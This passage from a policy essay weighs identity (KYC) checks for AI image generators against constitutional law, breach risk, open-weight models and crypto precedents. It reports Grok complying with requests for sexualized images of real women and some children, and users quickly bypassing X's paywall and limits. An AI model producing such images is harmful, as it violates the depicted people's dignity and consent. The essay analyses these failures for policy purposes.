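In the second case, prosecutors charged a Georgia man over an unregistered still and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Treasury agents subpoenaed his records from two banks, and neither bank told him. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records because they belonged to the banks. The majority reasoned that his checks were "not confidential communications" and that he had voluntarily shown them to bank employees. Under what lawyers call the third-party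 doctrine, someone who gives information to a company takes the risk that the company will pass it to the government.

These precedents help proponents somewhat. A company that runs a generator is arguably more involved in a picture than a bank is in a payment, because its machine draws the picture. But unlike a bank check, a prompt may describe a dead parent, a sexual fantasy or a cartoon of the president, and the person who writes it probably doesn't expect a clerk to read it.

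The Supreme Court also narrowed the third-party doctrine in June 2026. In *Chatrie v. United States*, it held 6–3 that police carry out a search when they obtain a phone user's location history from Google, even if it covers only a couple of hours. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) highlights emails, documents, photographs and calendars as the majority's examples of other material that users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores it.

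A prompt is harder to classify, since it also resembles a search term. Fallon, a lawyer, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) argues that *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information, which could include search terms.

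*Miller* remains good law, and *Chatrie* would not stop a company from checking passports. *Chatrie* matters more when the company later gives the authorities what a customer typed or uploaded. Banks report suspicious activity to FinCEN without a warrant, but a company that runs a generator might run into Fourth Amendment problems under the same duty.

### Giving a name before speaking

Neither of the 1970s decisions settled much about speech. Miller made no claim under the First Amendment, which protects free expression. The ACLU did make one in 1974, because its bank records could reveal its members, but the Court called the claim premature since the government had not asked for the names. Pictures and videos generally count as speech in American law, so a rule about who may use a tool for making them would probably face a First Amendment test that the bank rules have not faced.

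American courts have protected anonymous speakers for decades. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets, and the Supreme Court overturned the fine in 1995. The Court called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority", according to the Federal Election Commission's summary of the case. In 2002 the Court struck down an Ohio village's rule that people needed a permit to go door to door for a cause, partly because they had to give their names to get one. An identity check at an image generator would also make people identify themselves before they speak. A government employee who wants to depict the president as a pig might decide not to if a company will keep her passport number with the image.

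Proponents can reply that McIntyre would have had to print her name on every leaflet, whereas a KYC rule would reveal a user's name only to the company. They can also cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Court upheld a Texas law that makes commercial websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, sites can use government identification or public or private transactional data to check ages.

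Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech by its content, so the government must show that it chose the least restrictive means of meeting a compelling need. In *Paxton* the majority applied an easier test, intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that minors have no constitutional right to this material and that the Texas law burdened adults only incidentally. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) suggests that, on a broad reading of the decision, the easier test might apply to other laws aimed at unprotected speech, such as fraud. CSAM is also unprotected, so a legislature could defend an identity rule for generators on the same ground.

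The comparison has limits. The Texas law requires sites to check only a visitor's age and forbids them to keep the identifying information afterwards, while KYC depends on keeping it. The law also covered material that minors had no right to see, whereas most of what people ask a general-purpose generator to make is presumably lawful for everybody. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, thought even the Texas check would deter adults, because a website that knows their viewing habits could sell the information or "be hacked or subpoenaed". The free-speech group FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* is harsher, describing the decision as apparently driven by the outcome the majority wanted.

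A rule that covered only realistic edits of photographs of real people would probably be easier to defend than one that covered everyone who opens an account, because a larger share of the images it affected would be unlawful.

### Searching on the government's orders

Compulsory monitoring could also damage the prosecutions that proponents want. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so a private company that screens uploads for its own reasons needs no warrant. But if the government compels the search, or pushes hard enough for it, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railroads. It did so even where the regulations only permitted the tests, because the government had made clear that it wanted them done.

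In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children was a government entity or agent when it opened an email that AOL's software had flagged. If a statute ordered generators to scan every uploaded photograph, a defendant could likewise argue that the scan was an unconstitutional search and ask the judge to exclude the results. Congress has avoided this problem so far because the law that requires online services to report apparent CSAM expressly does not require them to look for it.

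Proponents can cite *Shultz*, where the argument that the banks were government agents failed. They can also cite *Miller*, where the Court added that the customer would have lost even if the banks had been government agents, because he had no protected interest in the records. The argument from *Miller* depends on how closely a prompt resembles a check. Miotti and Wasil's negligence rule might fare somewhat better in court than a direct order to scan, because companies could choose their own methods, but after *Skinner* strong encouragement may be enough to make a company a government agent. If the law only required companies to block abusive images, prosecutors would receive little evidence for a judge to exclude.

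### Passport scans that leak

An identity rule creates files worth stealing. Tea, an American app on which women warn each other about men, asked new users for photographs to show they were women. In July 2025 intruders accessed about 72,000 images in an old storage system, including some 13,000 selfies and identity photographs, and copies appeared on the message board 4chan. In October the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach involving a customer-service contractor might have exposed identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age.

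Hiring a specialist to check identities does not remove the risk of exposing personal records. In February 2026 the news site Cybernews reported finding an unprotected database of about a billion personal records, which it linked to the identity-checking firm IDMerit. The firm denied that anyone had compromised its systems, and finding the database unprotected does not prove that criminals copied it.

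Claims about Persona, which checks identities for OpenAI, need more caution. The same month, independent researchers reported finding code for Persona's web interface openly readable on a server for government work. It included functions for comparing faces with watchlists and for filing suspicious activity reports with FinCEN. The researchers presented this as evidence of a surveillance system that reports OpenAI's users to the government. But banks need such functions too, so their presence in the code does not show that OpenAI has ever used them. The researchers also found no customers' documents, so this was not a leak of users' passports. The incident is still a reason to ask what Persona does with OpenAI users' data.

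A breach at an image service could be more embarrassing than most, because the leaked files might link a person's passport to every image that person had requested. Someone could also use a leaked selfie, submitted for an identity check, to make a deepfake.

A company can delete the scan after checking it, but Tea said it had kept the old images to meet law-enforcement requirements, and a KYC rule would give every service it covered a similar reason to keep records. However, an American bank has to keep the customer's details and a description of the document, including any number on it, but not a copy. A rule for generators could do the same, which would leave no pictures of passports to steal, though names and numbers could still leak.

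### Customers without papers, and customers not worth the trouble

Some people have no suitable identification to show. University of Maryland researchers found in a 2023 survey that nearly 21 million American citizens of voting age had no current driver's license, and about 2.6 million had no government photo identification at all. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity. Banks can check some customers against a credit file instead, but a teenager or a recently arrived refugee may not have one.

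Other customers have identity documents and are still turned away. A bank earns little from a small money-transfer shop or a charity working in Syria, but it could face a large fine if one of their payments reaches a terrorist. Closing the account is cheaper than investigating it. Dropping whole groups of customers this way is called de-risking. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated in 2018 that 80 percent of banks near the southwest border limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because such customers drew extra oversight. A 2023 Treasury strategy listed money-transfer firms, charities working in dangerous places and small foreign banks among the most affected.

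Image services would have a similar incentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sex-education charity brings a provider $200 a year in profit, but reviewing its flagged pictures costs $500 a year. The provider loses $300 a year by keeping an honest customer, before considering the risk of a fine. It might reasonably decide to refuse all customers who work with nudity, including artists who draw nudes.

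Providers can limit this harm by asking for identity only when someone tries a risky use, as Shah and colleagues suggest. A person without identity documents could then still make pictures of landscapes. A law could also require providers to assess customers individually and offer an appeal. Bank regulators have long told banks to assess customers individually, with limited success. But losing access to an image generator is a much smaller hardship than losing a bank account, at least for people who do not need the generator for work.

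### Proving a fact without giving a name

Privacy-preserving credentials would let users prove something about themselves without handing over a document. An issuer, such as a government, checks a person once and puts a digitally signed set of facts on their phone. To show a website that the person is over 18, the phone can send a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the signed birth date is far enough in the past without revealing the date or anything else. European Union law requires member states to offer, by the end of 2026, digital identity wallets that let people disclose selected facts, though some wallets may reveal more than a zero-knowledge proof would.

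Proof of age would do little about deepfakes, since adults make them too. A pseudonym that stays the same at one service would be more useful. Suppose the credential contains a secret number *x* that the phone never reveals. For a service *s*, the phone computes

*P* = *H*(*s*)^*x*

where *H* turns the service's name into an element of a suitable mathematical group. The phone also proves that the same *x* is part of a credential the government signed. The user gets the same *P* on every visit, so a banned user cannot return under a new account, provided the government issues only one credential per person and keeps *x* the same when someone replaces a phone. At another service *H*(*s*) is different, so *P* is too, and cryptographers believe that linking the two is infeasible for anyone who does not know *x*.

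This would make bans last without a store of passports, but it would prevent services from warning each other about a banned user. Investigators would also get less. With a warrant, they could obtain the prompts, the pictures and *P*, and they would know that one person had made all of the pictures, but the service could not tell them who it was.

In 2001, the cryptographers Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya showed how a credential could allow an exception. The user also gives the service an encrypted copy of their identity and a proof that it is genuine, while a separate authority holds the key. A court could then order the authority to decrypt one person's name, much as Al Mustafa proposed. A thief who broke into the service would find pictures and pseudonyms but could not read the names without the key.

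China's state-issued code divides the information in roughly this way, with the state holding the names. This protects people much better from a careless image company than from the government. The employee with the pig cartoon would still have to trust whoever held the key, and a refugee without papers might be unable to get the credential.

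## What downloaded weights remove, duty by duty

Passport checks and pseudonyms both need users to go through a service, and someone who runs open weights on a home computer doesn't go through one. Critics of KYC for image generators therefore argue that it would defeat itself, because people who want to make abusive pictures would move to downloaded models and only honest users would still show their passports.

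How many abusers would move to downloaded weights depends on which tools they use now and how easily they would switch. It is easier to work out what a company could still do about someone who had already moved.

### One man and one downloaded model

Suppose a man wants fake nudes of a colleague. He downloads an image model from a public website and runs it on his own computer with an adapter trained on her photographs.

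A website that hosts model weights could make people prove their identity before downloading them. Some developers already use a milder check, the gated download, which requires people to log in and accept terms or wait for approval. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later someone posted a link to a copy on 4chan. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites that release as evidence that restrictions on who may use a model are hard to enforce.

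An identity check before download identifies only the first recipient, because the file works equally well for whoever gets it next. If a developer verifies 10,000 people and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of putting a copy on the open internet (both numbers are invented), the chance that nobody does is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The developer could hide a different mark in each copy to trace the leaker, but that would not identify the man in the example.

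The website's operator could also ask the downloader what he wants the model for and rate his risk based on the answer. He could say he wants to make landscapes, and the operator could not check whether that is true because, unlike a bank or a hosted service, it cannot see what he does after the download.

How much a developer can monitor downloaded weights depends on where the user runs the model. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between a person's own machine, a general cloud service such as Microsoft Azure, and a specialized host that offers particular models. By default, the developer sees no prompts or pictures in any of the three. A specialized host knows which model it is running, so the developer could arrange some monitoring with it, but a model on the user's own machine has no host to arrange this with. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, as Stable Diffusion's developers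 did in 2022, but the filter runs under the user's control and alerts nobody, and Kapoor and colleagues consider such guardrails easy to get around.

Developers have more influence before release. They can leave sexual images out of the training data, for example, so that the model is bad at drawing nudes. That doesn't require knowing who the users are, but users can add the missing ability with an adapter.

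A company can only report what it has noticed. When a man makes a picture of a colleague with downloaded weights, the first other person to see it may be a friend he sends it to, or the colleague herself. The website could report the download, but if he downloaded a general-purpose image model, the same report would apply to a great many artists and hobbyists. Investigators would learn much more from a report that he had downloaded an adapter that depicts one private individual.

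A user who has downloaded the model keeps it even if the website closes his account. Taking the file down would not help much either, because users can redistribute weights over the developer's objections, as Kapoor and colleagues note. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and other users soon re-uploaded the same weights. A developer can refuse him its next model, but he may be satisfied with the one he has.

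When a user runs downloaded weights on his own computer, the only records are on its disk, which may hold the pictures, the adapter and perhaps the prompts. These could be strong evidence if the police seized the computer, but he can delete them, unlike records held by a bank. The police also need a suspect before they can get a warrant, and KYC was supposed to help them find one.

### Downloaders, publishers and private use

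People who say that open models make users anonymous may mean that nobody knows who downloaded a model or who published it, or that nobody sees what people do with it. A law could partly change the first two but could do very little about private use.

It is possible to know who downloaded a model without knowing how people use it, and the reverse. A teacher might download a model through a verified account in her own name and still make every picture in private. Someone else might copy the same model from a friend's memory stick and run it on a rented machine. No website would have a record of that download, but the rental company would know who is paying.

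Companies mostly publish large models under their own names, but adapters often come from hobbyists who use pseudonyms. Checking the identities of these hobbyists might achieve more than checking those of downloaders, because thousands of people could use a single adapter that depicts an actress. A publisher who wants an audience also has to use a site that people can find. Kapoor and colleagues think stopping the spread of image models is generally not feasible, but they call a crackdown on models tailored to non-consensual intimate imagery "feasible and warranted". Such a crackdown would not catch someone who trained their own adapter and never shared it.

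Even if every downloader and publisher were identified, people could still use the models privately. To stop that, a government would need software on people's computers that inspected what they made, which goes well beyond anything the bank rules require.

### What home computers can run in 2026

Graphics card memory is usually the main limit on running a model at home, since it has to hold the weights the card is working with. A rough estimate of the memory needed is the number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each and 7 gigabytes at one byte. Quantization saves memory by storing the numbers less precisely, which lowers quality to some degree. Offloading saves more of the card's memory by keeping parts of the model in the computer's ordinary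 memory until the card needs them, but the model runs more slowly.

*Ovis-Image Technical Report* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter image model that fits on one high-end graphics card and comes close to the leading closed systems at rendering legible text in images. Image models were bad at this for years, and it matters for fraud because a fake letter or screenshot needs readable text.

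Developers are also getting models to run on cheaper graphics cards. The paper *The Weight Is Over* (September 2026) replaces the 4-billion-parameter component that interprets prompts in FLUX.2-klein, an open image model, with a small translator that draws on a text model already on the device. The modified model recovers much of the original quality. Together with quantization and offloading, this change lets many more home computers generate pictures fast enough for interactive use.

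Video needs more memory. LTX's *Best Open Source AI Video Generation Models In 2026* presents its own LTX-2.5, which generates video and sound together and has a compressed version for cards with 32 gigabytes. LTX says the model has 22 billion parameters, so at one byte each the weights would take up about 22 of those gigabytes. Nvidia's first consumer card with 32 gigabytes went on sale in January 2025 for about $2,000. LTX-2.5's full set of files is roughly 66 gigabytes, according to Magic Hour's *2 open-weight AI video models*. The article also covers MiniMax H3, a video model whose weights came out on August 3, 2026. H3 also produces sound, and it can start from a first or last frame or from reference images and video.

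Smaller video models run on much older equipment. Thunder Compute's *Best Open Source AI Video Generation Models* lists a compressed version of Wan 2.2 that makes 720p video, a basic high-definition format, with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. The free program described in DeepBeepMeep's *WanGP* can run certain models with 6 gigabytes and supports a series of Nvidia cards first released in 2016. These are minimum figures, mostly from companies that sell video or computing services, and they don't cover how long a clip takes to make or how good it looks. But a fairly ordinary gaming computer is probably enough to make a single fake picture.

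### FinCEN's line between holding money and supplying software

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem in cryptocurrency. Self-hosted wallet software lets people keep the secret keys to their own coins and pay others without going through a company. As with a downloaded image model, no firm is in a position to check the user.

In May 2019 FinCEN issued guidance on which crypto businesses count as money transmitters, which must register with it, run an anti-money-laundering program and report suspicious activity. Under the guidance, a company that holds customers' coins is a money transmitter, but a person who spends their own coins from a self-hosted wallet is not. Similarly, a business that hides where coins came from by accepting them and sending them on is a money transmitter, but a developer who only supplies the software for doing so is not, because providing a tool is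 a different business from moving money.

A comparable rule for image models would impose KYC duties on a company that generates images for customers, but not on a developer that only publishes weights. China's identity rule covers services, so it has roughly the same limit.

The American government went further in the case of Tornado Cash, a mixer made up of a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. A blockchain is a public record of every payment between addresses. Someone who wants to hide a payment of 100 coins sends them to a Tornado Cash pool, receives a secret code, and later uses it to withdraw 100 coins to a new address. Anyone can see the deposits and withdrawals, but it is hard to tell which deposit matches which withdrawal. In 2020 the developers held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed their own control over the pools, and after that nobody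 could change the pools or switch them off.

The Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, which barred Americans from dealing with it. Its announcement, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), put the amount laundered through it at more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean state hackers. *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, gives a much lower figure for criminal proceeds, more than $1 billion.

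Six users of the mixer sued, and in November 2024 they won on appeal. The law allowed the Treasury to block the "property" of foreigners. Judge Willett (2024), who wrote the opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody owns a program when nobody can keep others from using it. Willett also observed that anyone with an internet connection, including the North Koreans, could still use the pools despite the sanctions. But the ruling interpreted a 1977 statute, and Willett noted that Congress might choose to update it.

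The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash on March 21, 2025, and told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025) that the dispute was moot. It attributed the decision to a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" in sanctioning activity of this kind, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*.

Prosecutors have had more success against one of the developers, Roman Storm, whom a New York jury convicted in August 2025 of conspiring to run a business that transmitted criminal money. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Before the trial, the judge had ruled that such a business need not control the money it moves, so FinCEN's distinction gave Storm less protection than he had hoped. The conviction carries a maximum sentence of five years, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a crypto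 advocacy group. In late August 2026 the judge had still not ruled on his request for an acquittal, and set a retrial on the other two charges for April 26, 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

Storm's lawyers have also cited a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music. A developer of image models might try the same argument, although the Cox case was about copyright.

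The two Tornado Cash cases suggest that a government has more success against people who run a service than against code that is already public. A developer who only published weights could reasonably claim to be just a software supplier. One who also ran a website where people could use them, charged a fee and knew that customers were making fake nudes would look more like the business that prosecutors accused Storm of running. Willett's property argument may not carry over, however, because a company can own the copyright in software it has no practical way to withdraw.

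### An image doesn't have to be cashed out

Image regulators are in a weaker position than the comparison with crypto suggests. As Willett explained, the North Korean hackers had to launder their coins before they could exchange them for ordinary money. The exchanges that pay out dollars are generally money transmitters with KYC duties, so regulators can leave self-hosted wallets alone and still have a good chance of catching the money when it is cashed out.

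An image, by contrast, is usable as soon as it appears on the screen. The man in the example can look at it, or send it to a friend through an encrypted messaging app, without a firm having to exchange it for something else first.

Fraud is a partial exception. A scammer with a fake clip of a finance minister earns nothing until victims pay, and most will pay through a bank or an exchange. A blackmailer with a fake nude usually wants money too. In these cases, existing bank rules might do more good than new rules for generators, but they do little to help a girl whose classmates made a fake nude to humiliate her.

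Crypto transactions are also recorded on a public ledger, while pictures made at home are not. Once investigators connect an address to a person, they can look back through everything that address has sent and received.

A mixer also needs many users, whereas a downloaded image model works just as well when nobody else is using it. If five people have each put 100 coins into a pool, an observer who knows nothing else has a one in five chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit, but with only one depositor the match is certain. Sanctions that scare off honest users therefore make the mixer less useful to criminals, even while the code keeps running.

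### Why developers publish weights

Kapoor and colleagues are 25 researchers, some from organizations that publish or host open models, such as Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. They think open release has large benefits, most of which come from the same properties that make KYC difficult.

Downloaded weights protect privacy. A clinic can use them to edit photographs of patients' injuries on its own computers, without sending the photographs to another company. Someone making fake nudes gets the same privacy for the same reason, and it would be hard to take it away from only one of them.

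Researchers need weights to study how a model works internally. They also need the model to stay available, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a hosted model that the company has retired. Some work is impossible with a company's filters in place, such as simulating abusive speech to study it. But to find out whether a model picked up a bias from its training pictures, researchers also need the pictures, which developers of open models often don't release.

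Open weights also help smaller firms compete. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 language models took 3.3 million hours of chip time, worth about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices. A small company can build on the result without paying for that training again. But it will probably still depend on the same few chip makers and cloud companies, so open weights do less for competition in those markets.

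They also object to letting one company decide what a model may produce. If a hosted service refuses to draw a satirist's cartoon, open weights let the satirist use another model or change the one they have.

### How much one more model adds

To judge the risks, Kapoor and colleagues propose looking at marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models and older tools. In symbols, it is

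*R* = *H*(with the release) − *H*(without it)

where *H* is the expected harm from one kind of misuse. Their test begins by saying who would misuse the model and how, how serious the problem already was, and what defenses existed. It then asks for evidence that open models make things worse, how easily new defenses could cope, and what assumptions the answer depends on. When they applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, six were missing at least part of the analysis.

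They then applied the test themselves. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders can use the new ones too. For non-consensual intimate imagery, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" and that plausible defenses seemed hard. People had long made fake nudes in Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. But people could adapt open models to depict a particular person, and even someone with no skill could then use the adapted models. Their conclusion deserves some weight, since many of them are sympathetic to open release.

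How much risk an open model adds depends on what it is compared with. It adds a lot compared with a hosted service that refuses nearly every abusive request, but less compared with Grok in early 2026, which made sexualized pictures of people who had not consented. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe without checking how well their safeguards work.

The test also has a weakness when developers apply it to one release at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first good open image model leads to 1,000 additional victims a year, and that each of the next nine adds only 10, because anyone who wants a fake nude can already make one. Each of the nine later developers can truthfully say that its model adds little. Withdrawing any single model would achieve almost nothing, because people would use the others. So a low marginal risk in 2026 may mostly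 reflect how much earlier releases already made possible.

Newer abilities need a new risk assessment. Models such as LTX-2.5 and MiniMax H3 make video with sound, which is probably more useful for impersonating a finance minister than for making a fake nude, which older models could already do. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, even a good assessment would not settle whether to publish a model, because their framework does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

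### A barrier for people who give up easily

Supporters of KYC can reply that a barrier does not have to stop everybody. Running a model at home takes a suitable computer, a large download and some patience. A boy who would upload a classmate's photograph to a phone app on impulse may not bother.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year would use a hosted app to make a fake nude of someone they know, and that the app's filters miss all of them. If identity checks led 700 of them to give up, 200 to carry on under their own names and 100 to move to a downloaded model, the number of offenders would fall by 70 percent. If 100 gave up, 200 carried on and 700 moved, it would fall by only 10 percent, and the police would lose the hosted service's logs on the 700. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth just from the fact that open weights exist.

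A case from January 2024 suggests that convenience can be a strong reason to use a hosted service. Voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the primary. Miotti and Wasil used the case to warn that people could download such software and avoid all oversight. But the man who made the recording told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs, a hosted service, and that the recording took less than 20 minutes to make and cost a dollar. One fake voice is weak evidence about images, and the man said he had not known what the recording was for.

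The hardware and skill needed to run a model are likely to deter the most determined offenders least. Someone who collects CSAM and already works to hide it will probably put up with a slow computer and a complicated program. Cheaper hardware will also lower the barrier for everyone else.

Nudification services built on open weights may matter more than people running the models at home, because visitors to these sites need only a browser. An impulsive boy can use one instead of an app that asks for his passport. A KYC law could legally apply to the sites, but their operators may be anonymous, abroad and unwilling to comply. So even a barrier meant only for casual users would have to deal with these sites, perhaps through the hosting companies and payment firms they rely on.

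## Whether identity checks identify or deter anyone

Two companies have introduced something like an identity check for image generation. OpenAI asks developers for government ID before they can use certain image models through its API. In January 2026 the social network X limited image generation in its chatbot Grok's replies to paying subscribers, whose card details it held. Neither company intended an experiment, but the results give some idea of whom such checks stop.

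### OpenAI's check on developers

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organizations would have to verify their identity before using some of its future models. It said the requirement was meant to support safe use of its most advanced systems (Gülen, *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, 2025).

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* currently requires a person to photograph an original, physical document such as a passport, driver's license or residence permit, and to take a selfie if OpenAI requests one. The company rejects scans, screenshots and digital driver's licenses. Each person can verify only one account or organization, and someone who tries to verify several may lose access. At launch the limit was one verification every 90 days, according to a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*. OpenAI now also has a separate check for businesses, which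 can cover a business's legal name, tax number and intended use of the models, and most of this check resembles what banks do when they open corporate accounts.

Nobody at OpenAI can manually override the result of an identity check, and the company does not give details of individual decisions. Some applicants can retry or appeal. Honest people can fail these checks. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues tested five commercial identity-checking products on 3,991 people in 2024, and one of the products that treated all demographic groups alike still wrongly rejected about 10 percent of participants.

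Suppose, using mostly invented numbers, that 100,000 people apply and 100 of them use a false identity. If the check catches 90 percent of the impostors and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the honest applicants, it turns away 90 impostors and 9,990 honest people. A bank has more ways to correct such mistakes because it does not have to rely on a document.

Developers have complained about similar problems. One in the 2025 thread submitted a blurry photograph of a license and could not try again because the link for a second attempt had expired. Another, in *Unable to Access GPT Image 1 Model Despite Verified Organization*, had been verified for months and still could not use the model. These are anecdotes from people with a grievance, and OpenAI's help page gives no figures for how often the check fails.

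OpenAI has applied the check to image models almost from the start. When gpt-image-1 reached the API later in April 2025, OpenAI withheld it from unverified organizations. Even a customer who had spent enough to reach Tier 5, a high usage tier, got the same refusal, according to the thread *Gpt-images-1 403*. A developer in *Image generation API not enabled on billing-enabled account* listed gpt-image-1.5 among the locked models.

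OpenAI's guide *Image generation* now warns developers that they "may need to complete" verification before using GPT Image models. The warning covers the whole family, although "may" allows exceptions. The guide names the 2.5 versions, Sunburst and Flare, and the condition presumably also applies to the 2.6 versions that developers were using by November 2026.

ChatGPT had offered the model behind gpt-image-1 since March 2025, and people could sign up with an email address. OpenAI also lets applicants who fail verification keep the access they already have. A developer locked out of the API could therefore still make pictures by hand with the same model in ChatGPT.

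OpenAI's identity check seems meant mainly to control what people build with the model, rather than to stop one man from making one fake nude, since a nudification service needs an API to handle thousands of requests automatically. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* offers a similar explanation. The research firm expected that OpenAI wanted to keep out malicious developers and those in certain countries, and to tie each developer to a single client organization. These aims are reasonable, but they make OpenAI's experience very weak evidence on whether having to show a passport would deter an individual.

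### The days when Grok drew only for subscribers

Grok began refusing image requests from non-subscribers overnight on January 8–9, 2026, after users had flooded X with sexualized pictures of real women and some children. According to TechSpot, the presumption was that subscribers would behave because X could identify them. On January 14, five or six days after the paywall took effect, X announced technical limits on pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

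The number of images fell significantly after the paywall, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European research group AI Forensics, reports that verified users made 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half in late December to below 10 percent on January 13 and 14.

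AI Forensics took the second drop as a sign that X had introduced safeguards, and the dates make it quite likely that X was already testing the limits it was about to announce. The drop therefore isn't clear evidence of deterrence, because the figures don't distinguish subscribers who decided against a request from those whose requests Grok refused.

Hourly counts from before January 13 would help, but few exist. Nolan reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted roughly 6,700 sexualized images an hour over one day before the paywall, or 85 percent of Grok's output on X. *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*, a news summary from The Gentle Light, attributes a second count to Oh of about 1,500 an hour, or 60 percent of output, after the paywall. The summary has no named author, so the second count should be treated with caution.

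If that figure is right, sexualized images fell by about 78 percent from 6,700. But verified users had been making 22 percent of all images, and 22 percent of 6,700 is 1,474, so subscribers who carried on as before would have produced almost all the images that remained. The match may be partly luck, because the 22 percent comes from a different sample that also includes harmless images. Still, these figures give no evidence that subscribers became more careful. The number seems to have fallen because everyone else lost the feature.

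People who lost the feature in one place could still use it elsewhere. Tech Brew (2026) reported that within hours people found simple workarounds that let any X user keep generating images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made pictures without a subscription. Conger and colleagues found that two weeks later the app and the website still let users make sexual content in private, and AI Forensics described some of that material as far more explicit than anything Grok had posted on X. Someone who disappeared from the public counts on January 9 may have stopped making images, or may have moved to the app, where outsiders could not count the pictures.

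The paywall was also a weak form of identification. X held a payment card and an account history, but Henry Ajder told Nolan that people can easily give false information or use temporary payment methods. So even if the paywall deterred nobody, a passport check might do better.

Ashley St. Clair told Nolan that the restriction was "not effective at all" and that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users. She is one victim, but her experience fits the finding that verified users were making more than a fifth of the images before the change. A spokesperson for Britain's prime minister said the paywall merely made the creation of unlawful images "a premium service", and the government called the change insulting to victims. The domestic abuse charity Refuge conceded that the paywall might slightly reduce the number of images and make offenders easier to trace, but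 thought this offered little comfort when so few cases of intimate image abuse end in conviction.

X evidently wanted safeguards beyond the paywall. In a statement reproduced by LexisNexis, it said its new technical limits applied to all users, "including paid subscribers", and described paid-only access as an extra layer of protection.

### Paying customers who carried on

Abuse continued while both the paywall and the technical limits were in place. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled public conversations with Grok from that period, between February 19 and March 27. An AI model screened 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image and flagged 2,643. One researcher reviewed those and confirmed 1,526 in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had complied.

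That is 3.05 percent of the conversations, or 2.94 percent without the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture. The study has no sample from before the paywall, so we can't tell whether abuse rose or fell. We also can't compare its 3 percent with AI Forensics' earlier figure of about half, because AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal attire, whatever the user had asked for.

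The small number of people responsible matters more to the argument about identity. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the 170 users with more than one confirmed case accounted for 56 percent of the total. The nine most active users accounted for 309 cases, about 34 each in five weeks. They did this in public, from accounts that X could connect to a payment. Fontana and colleagues saw only a sample, so the real numbers were almost certainly higher.

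Proponents of identity checks can take some encouragement from this concentration. If X had closed each account after its first confirmed case, and none of the users had come back, 839 cases would have remained, a reduction of 45 percent. The true reduction might have been larger, since some first cases in the sample were probably not the user's first. A passport check would make it harder for users to come back. But X did not need passports to close those nine accounts, and a company that leaves such accounts open would probably not achieve much by learning their owners' legal names.

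The problem also extended beyond public replies. In June 2026 IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described a WIRED investigation that found sexualized fakes of prominent women among Grok's public creations. xAI removed the ones WIRED had found.

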